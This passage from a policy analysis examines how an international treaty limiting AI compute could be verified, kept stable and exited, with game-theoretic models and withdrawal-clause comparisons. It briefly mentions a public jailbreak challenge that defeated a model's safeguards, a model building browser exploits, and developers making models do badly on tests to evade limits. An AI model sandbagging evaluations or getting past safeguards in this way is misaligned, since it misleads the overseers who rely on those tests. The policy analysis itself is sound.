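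The model also assumes that a discovery is clear and true. Evidence is often ambiguous, as the fifteen-year argument over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak shows. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government with doubts should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspections or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. This protects innocent countries from hasty accusations, but each step takes up some of the few months shown in the table.

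### Is AI easier to check than biology?

In one important respect, an AI agreement would be harder to break secretly than a ban on biological weapons. A biological weapons programme can grow its material from a small sample, in equipment that any vaccine maker owns. An AI programme has to buy chips from a few manufacturers or build its own chip industry, which Scher and Thiergart think would be very difficult to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips to the ingredients of chemical weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls.

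The advantage shrinks once a model exists, because a trained model, like a bacterial culture, is small and easy to copy. As developers find more efficient methods, they will also need fewer chips to train a model of a given ability, so counting chips will reveal less.

Intentions are about as hard to check in AI as in biology. The same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks, and the same model may do both. A limit on chips or operations would avoid the need to judge intentions, but it would also restrict harmless work. A treaty that banned only dangerous uses would face the same problem as the biological convention's general purpose criterion.

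Commercial secrets are a problem in both fields. A company's model files and training methods may be worth billions, and a rival could use them immediately. Inspections would therefore face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Several proposed technical checks could ease this trade-off by having a secure computer examine a model and report only whether it passed. Biology has no close equivalent, since an inspector who takes a sample from a laboratory may learn much more than whether the laboratory passed. But both sides would have to trust the secure computer, and engineers have not yet built one that is good enough.

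Governments may worry less about revealing where their data centres are. A rival could use these locations to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of military facilities, so that inspectors can visit them without learning unrelated secrets.

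### Optimists and sceptics

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible way to deal with every practical difficulty they identified. Their layers of verification also support one another, since anyone who tampered with chips would need helpers, who might talk. Scher and Thiergart are more confident. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed one very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Scher also worked on the draft treaty against superintelligence, so he has reason to want this conclusion to be true.

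Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, favour agreements on military AI but doubt that the tools for checking them are ready. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, they measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who add that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

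This argument is stronger against limits on capabilities than against limits on compute, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity. Fujimoto and Benz also say that progress happens in small laboratories and computing clusters. Frontier models are not trained that way today, but they could be in the future, and the optimists partly accept this. Baker and colleagues say that no agreement could permanently stop a given amount of compute or a given capability from spreading. They want verification to track the newest systems long enough for others to prepare defences.

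The disagreement is therefore partly about how much access governments would grant. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, install cameras and interview staff within a year or two, while devices that would protect secrets would take longer. An agreement that started soon would have to rely on the more intrusive methods, and the United States rejected the much milder visits proposed in the 2001 biological weapons protocol. If governments waited for those devices, they would start with more compute on both sides and, by Gan's reasoning, less time to catch cheating.

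## Would an AI agreement survive a change in who leads?

Even a member that never cheats may come to dislike an agreement's terms as its position changes. Powell argues that a bargain can fail if power shifts too far before the parties can renegotiate. AI improves much faster than battleships did, but the main threat to an agreement is one country gaining on another, which has happened more slowly.

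### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Estimates from 2026 disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own tests implied about two. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 3% gap on one benchmark in October,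 down from 15% earlier in the year.

When a test is too easy to separate the best models, percentage scores can make the gap between them look small. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are also harder to train for. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, although The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own.

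Sources also disagree about how the gap is changing. CAISI's data show it widening, while the independent index that The Decoder cites shows it roughly constant. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chips and tries to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

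One release can also quickly change who appears to lead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of coding websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models.

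This uncertainty would make it harder to agree on terms. If Beijing believes China is two months behind and Washington believes China is eight months behind, China will ask for more than the United States thinks China could win in a race.

The lead changes hands much more often among American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top of Epoch's index in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), but by 11 November Anthropic held the record alone (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An agreement that depended on which company led would need new terms every few weeks.

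### AI months and treaty years

A lead that stays the same in months can still become more valuable. The research organization METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks completed 80% of the time. If the length doubles every four months, a country seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks more than three times as long.

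A lead could compound if AI did most of the research on its successors, and past gaps would then be a poor guide to future ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work, according to Mantell and Stewart.

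Treaties take far longer to negotiate and bring into force than the changes in AI they would have to track. The Washington naval conference opened in November 1921, and its treaty took effect 21 months later. Soviet and American arms talks began in November 1969, and the ABM Treaty entered into force 35 months later. New START took about 22 months. Even the quickest of these processes took three times as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

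### What a fixed compute limit allows

A limit on training compute becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a cap set today permits gᵗ times as much effective compute after t years. If efficiency triples each year, the cap permits nine times as much after two years.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

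| Yearly improvement | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 times the cap | 3.3 times | 20 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 times | 28 times | 4,100 times |

The last column matters because Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out when to relax it. The five-year figures are probably too high, since a cap that also limited experiments would slow the search for better methods. But even the lowest rate would change a two-year limit considerably.

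In Epoch's data, for example, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on the index. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released 22 months later, scored 139 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth as many. That implies training efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.5 a year, though some of the gain may have come from learning from American models.

Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times the 10²⁴ operations that the draft superintelligence treaty would allow. If the number of operations needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could have trained one within the limit by about April 2026, 15 months after R1's release. If it falls by a factor of 1.8 each year, this would become possible around May 2027. The draft would ban some AI research to prevent this.

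An equal cap on the computing power used per model would also affect the United States and China differently. About 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The cap would remove part of the American advantage without affecting China's skill at using few chips. The treaty could therefore shift power between its members in a way that later made one of them want to leave.

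The American lead in AI might survive a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and use American chips. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The article concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It considers a slowdown by the United States alone, with China under no legal duty to stop, so the lead should be at least as safe under a limit that China also kept.

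### A capable state outside the agreement

Finke considers a state that is outside the agreement and was far behind, but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take twelve. If the outsider also had the skill, it could therefore catch up with the members within a year. Finke adds that this might be one of the rare cases in which a fundamental change of circumstances would let a state lawfully leave a treaty.

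An outsider could also start from others' published models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If members stopped advancing but companies kept publishing their models, outsiders would soon have nearly everything the members had. If members also stopped publishing, an outsider would have to make its own discoveries, which ChinaTalk's estimate suggests is much slower.

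A state that is behind in AI can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Members of an agreement might then want the most capable models for defence, which a limit would deny them.

Over 80% of recent computing capacity is in the United States and China, so few other states could make much progress in AI without buying chips that these two and their suppliers could refuse to sell. An agreement without China would leave a much stronger state than these outside its limits, as the INF Treaty left China.

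### Why members might break the agreement

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). The same reasoning suggests that members would break an agreement if the first country to build self-improving AI could gain a permanent lead.

This argument assumes that an early lead would last, that a secret breach would produce one before the other side responds, and that the race would not be too dangerous for the winner. The United States has been ahead since at least 2023 without making its lead permanent, which is some evidence against the first assumption. That evidence is limited, because nobody has yet had AI that could replace most AI researchers.

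Governments may act on the argument even if the evidence is weak. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China matters more than measured gaps. If so, an American government might be as likely to refuse a limit with a twelve-month lead as with a six-month lead.

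### When an agreement could be stable

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a verified agreement could hold. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden work. Their model has two states, each of which can keep the agreement or break it and start a race. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. A race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability p, and a state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win any race that avoids catastrophe with probability q. Neither state gains by breaking it if

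W(1 − p)q < 1

They take 1.5 as a reasonable upper limit for W and 10% as a reasonable lower limit for p. With those values, breaking the agreement makes sense only for a state with at least a 74% chance of winning afterwards. Other values change this threshold considerably.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | Agreement is stable if the first to break it has a chance of winning below |
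|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last case, an agreement between equal rivals can't hold even if each notices a breach immediately, because whoever breaks it has at least an even chance of winning. The value of winning, W, therefore matters as much as inspections do. Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put W near 1, while one that values every extra piece of territory or wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10.

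As evidence of the risk, they cite a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk is higher without coordination. But the agreement's appeal depends on how large governments believe the risk is, and a president who thinks it is 1% would find the agreement less attractive.

The model's assumption that defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe is also generous. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat. If defeat were valued at 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%.

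Fast detection lowers q because the honest side can restart its own work before the cheat has built a large lead. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations may be safer than chips that block them. If one state finds a way around the blocking, its rival is stuck with restricted chips until it can unlock them. With chips that only report, every state can respond, though the race that follows could be sudden and dangerous.

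The leader has less reason to join an agreement in the first place. With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, a country with an 80% chance of winning a race expects 1.08 from racing, more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The other country expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could offer the leader a better deal and still gain.

A rough calculation combining this model with Powell's condition suggests that an agreement could survive a gradual loss of the lead better than a sudden reversal. The agreement is worth 2 to both states together and a race is worth 1.35, so they gain 0.65 by agreeing. Suppose the weaker state's chance of winning a race rises from 20% to 50% before they can renegotiate. Its expected result from a race rises by about 0.41, which is less than the joint gain from agreeing, so new terms could keep both sides in. If its chance jumps to 80% instead, its expected result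 rises by 0.81, which is more than the joint gain, and the bargain may fail. The estimates since 2023 look much more like a gradual loss of the lead, but a breakthrough that rivals couldn't copy could produce a sudden reversal.

### Limits that adjust themselves

A treaty could lower its compute cap automatically to offset better methods. If the cap fell to a third each year and methods improved threefold, effective compute would stay constant. But after two years, developers would have about three times the intended amount if methods improved 5.3 times a year, and about a third of it if they improved 1.8 times a year. At the middle and high rates, a falling cap would still keep effective compute closer to the intended amount than a fixed cap would, but the rate of improvement would remain uncertain.

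A falling cap also becomes harder to check. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations and falls to a third of its previous level each year would reach about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. That is below the 10²² operations at which supervision of training would begin under the draft treaty, so inspectors would have to watch many more ordinary computers.

The parties could instead adjust the cap to measured progress, but a developer can keep an efficient method secret or make its model do badly on a test. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate the thresholds continually, since no device could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving out the special processor. They also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules for existing chips could only become looser. That would reassure owners who fear abusive rules later, but better methods would require tighter rules.

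Members might also raise their limit if an outsider approached it, much as the London naval treaty let its members build more ships in response to other countries. That would reduce the outsider's advantage but allow the more powerful AI that the agreement was meant to prevent.

No formula for the cap would settle how the United States and China should share the benefits after their positions changed. Similarly, the London treaty's adjustments did not settle Japan's demand for equality. An AI agreement would need a way to renegotiate the division of benefits within months, and the governments would still have to agree on the new division.

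## Would a right to withdraw make an AI agreement stronger or weaker?

If governments can't agree on new terms quickly enough, a dissatisfied member will look for a way to leave. A treaty can allow withdrawal, penalize it or forbid it. Finke points out that most proposals for limiting AI concentrate on the limits and barely address how those limits would end.

### Three ways out

Members might end an agreement because it has achieved its purpose, or relax it in stages, for example by raising the compute cap each time they meet an agreed safety goal. A high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. One member might also leave early, while the others still think the limits are necessary. Finke wants a treaty that makes early departure less likely than success.

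He assumes that China and NATO members have capped the compute used to train a model, that some weaker states remain outside the agreement, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### When would it be safe to lift the limits?

Finke applies four tests to possible conditions for relaxing or ending the limits. A condition is accurate if it holds only once AI is safe enough to develop, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. It is verifiable if every member can tell whether it holds. It preserves sovereignty if governments can still act on their own judgement, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully. He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

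| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
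| Members set the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when the term ends. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would also spend the final years preparing to race.

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for withdrawal, but someone has to judge that progress. Members could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But a government more worried about unemployment might reject the answer, and few governments would let a council decide for them.

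Members could instead set narrower goals, such as a model that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members who relied on the first result would have relaxed the treaty's limits too early.

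A lack of incidents is weaker evidence than the "medium" rating suggests, because the models in use under a cap may behave differently from the stronger ones that would follow. Someone who opposes relaxing the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

Under a joint global project, governments would develop frontier AI together and would no longer have to race. But they have little experience of cooperating so closely, and if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

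Finke recommends a five-year agreement without choosing among the safety goals. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for lifting the agreement's limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research and left the limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke's limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them would be settled later.

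This postpones the hardest question. It also lets a state that wants to end the limits do so easily, by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. New START ended in much the same way. The limits could instead continue until members agreed to lift them, but then a state that benefited from them could keep them in place forever.

### Where four months comes from

Finke's proposal would also let a member leave during the five years, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. He has in mind an outside state that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to respond when the outsider finished.

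A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

Finke's figure for the notice period depends on how high the cap is. An H100 chip performs very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them could reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. An outsider could use an existing data centre, so even four months' notice would be too long. Finke accepts that the period should be shorter if smaller data centres are enough.

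The larger problem is that he chose the period to suit a member with a good reason to leave, but the other members also need protection from one that simply wants to win a race.

### Preparing before the announcement

A cap on training runs doesn't stop a member from preparing for a larger run. Before giving notice, it could lawfully build data centres, buy chips and test its methods on small runs. It could then start training on the day its notice period ended.

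Suppose the other members take a month to react, give notice themselves and start preparing. The table shows how many months the leaver could train before the others could begin, depending on how long they need to prepare.

| Notice period | Others need 4 months | Others need 8 months | Others need 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 months | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |

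With four months' notice, the other members could restrict chip sales to the leaver and start talks, but they could hardly finish even the fastest data centre. Six months would help if they already had most of what they needed. In twelve months they could build even a gigawatt-scale data centre. The leaver would still have a one-month head start, because the others would take a month to give their own notice. A treaty could remove that head start by releasing all members at the same time, as the Washington Naval Treaty did.

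A five-month head start would cancel most of China's average seven-month lag if China had it, or extend the American lead to a year if the United States did.

The leaver could also start training secretly during the notice period. If the others have a 5% chance of discovering this each month, the leaver would go undetected about 81% of the time over four months, 74% over six and 54% over twelve. Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect. But that may not deter a government that has already decided to leave, as Canada's exit from Kyoto suggests.

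A twelve-month period would therefore protect the remaining members better, but it would hurt a member responding to an outsider. If the outsider needed four months to build its data centre, the member would stay bound for another eight. Members could respond to the outsider without withdrawing, by raising their limits together as the London naval treaty allowed. They would then have less need to leave, and the treaty could require a full year's notice.

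### The case for no withdrawal clause

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A member would then have no outsider to catch up with, and its departure would be the main danger. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over how the United States left the ABM Treaty and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

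The Washington treaty is better evidence for a minimum term than for a ban on leaving. It bound its members for almost 15 years, and Japan ended it on the earliest date allowed. Drafters who wanted a ban would have to write it into the text, because a treaty with no provision on withdrawal may still allow members to leave.

The objection to an agreement without a right to withdraw is that governments would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. Finke shares this concern. He expects states to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits unusually fast, and thinks a government with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. A president who opposes global limits on AI would be unlikely to sign an agreement without a right to withdraw.

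The argument about cheating applies to some states more than others. In the model by Aarne and Petrie, suppose that a state values winning the race at 3 and keeping the agreement at 1, and that a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the state leaves openly and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 1.35. If it cheats and has a 70% chance, the payoff is 1.89. A state that wants to win would therefore cheat even if it could lawfully leave. A withdrawal clause mainly helps with a state that wants relief from the agreement, for instance because it no longer believes in the danger or suspects that others are cheating.

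A treaty can restrict withdrawal without banning it. Huikuri (2023) compares the Paris Agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal with the Energy Charter Treaty, which keeps protecting existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. An AI treaty could similarly require a state that leaves to keep its data centres open to inspectors for several years. That state could train whatever models it liked, but its rivals would know roughly what it was doing.

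A withdrawal clause probably makes an agreement stronger while capable states remain outside it, because members would otherwise have to choose between breaking the agreement and falling behind those states. If every capable state had joined, a minimum term of several years with no early exit would be safer, provided governments would accept it.

### Leaving without the chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal but makes it far more costly than Finke's proposal does.

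| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, perhaps two more | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Who can relax the limits | The members, on conditions a new organization proposes | A council led by the United States and China, by consensus |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties before leaving | Keep to the limits | Also give up or disable AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
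| Treatment afterwards | Not specified | Sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if the state pursues superintelligence |

The duty to give up chips would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a departing country would lose nearly all its AI data centres. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they found. Their closest precedent for punishing a former member is the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and they acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

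These terms might restrain a small state that depends on imported chips. They are much less believable against the United States or China, since neither would willingly hand over its chips and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. A great power that wanted to leave would have good reason to hide chips first or ignore the withdrawal procedure.

The limits might also last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Other possible requirements include expert consensus, strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project. Either the United States or China could block the change.

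### Keys to each other's chips

Members could rely less on promises if they controlled one another's AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that lets a chip perform a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets a new licence. If Chinese chips needed American licences and American chips needed Chinese ones, each government could stop or slow the other's chips by refusing to renew their licences.

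Scher and colleagues mention two other methods. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters, or members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could seize it if its owner left the agreement.

If licences lasted three months, a member that announced its departure could lose the use of its locked chips before Finke's four-month notice period ended. Its earlier preparations would then be worth little unless it also had unlocked chips. A country with its own chip industry could still make some unlocked chips, but Aarne and Petrie expect production to grow slowly enough for others to react. Older chips are a bigger gap. If 5% of four million existing chips fell outside the system, a leaver would have 200,000, twice as many as in one of the 100,000-chip clusters described earlier.

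Members would also have to decide whose signature a licence needs:

- If every major power had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute.
- If one signature were enough, a major power that left could sign its own licences.
- If two out of three blocs had to sign, two could act together against the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all the major powers to approve new rules but only some of them to extend existing ones. Chips without current approval could be limited to basic work, such as small computations or running models already judged safe. This would make a shutdown less harmful, though it would be hard to build into early versions.

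Keys would also increase the reward for secret cheating. A state that found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to renew its rival's licences and race alone. If this raised its chance of winning to 90%, it would expect about 1.2 from breaking the agreement, even if it valued winning at only 1.5. That is more than the 1 it gets from keeping the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model.

The technology isn't ready either. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), all sides would need to be able to inspect the design of the processors that enforce the rules, and the devices would have to resist tampering by governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such devices conceptual and recommends working on simpler licences in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart think building the protection into the chips themselves might take three to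 five years.

The United States would also have far more to lose than China. If both countries locked all the AI computing capacity delivered to them since 2022, Beijing could switch off over seven times as much of it as Washington could.
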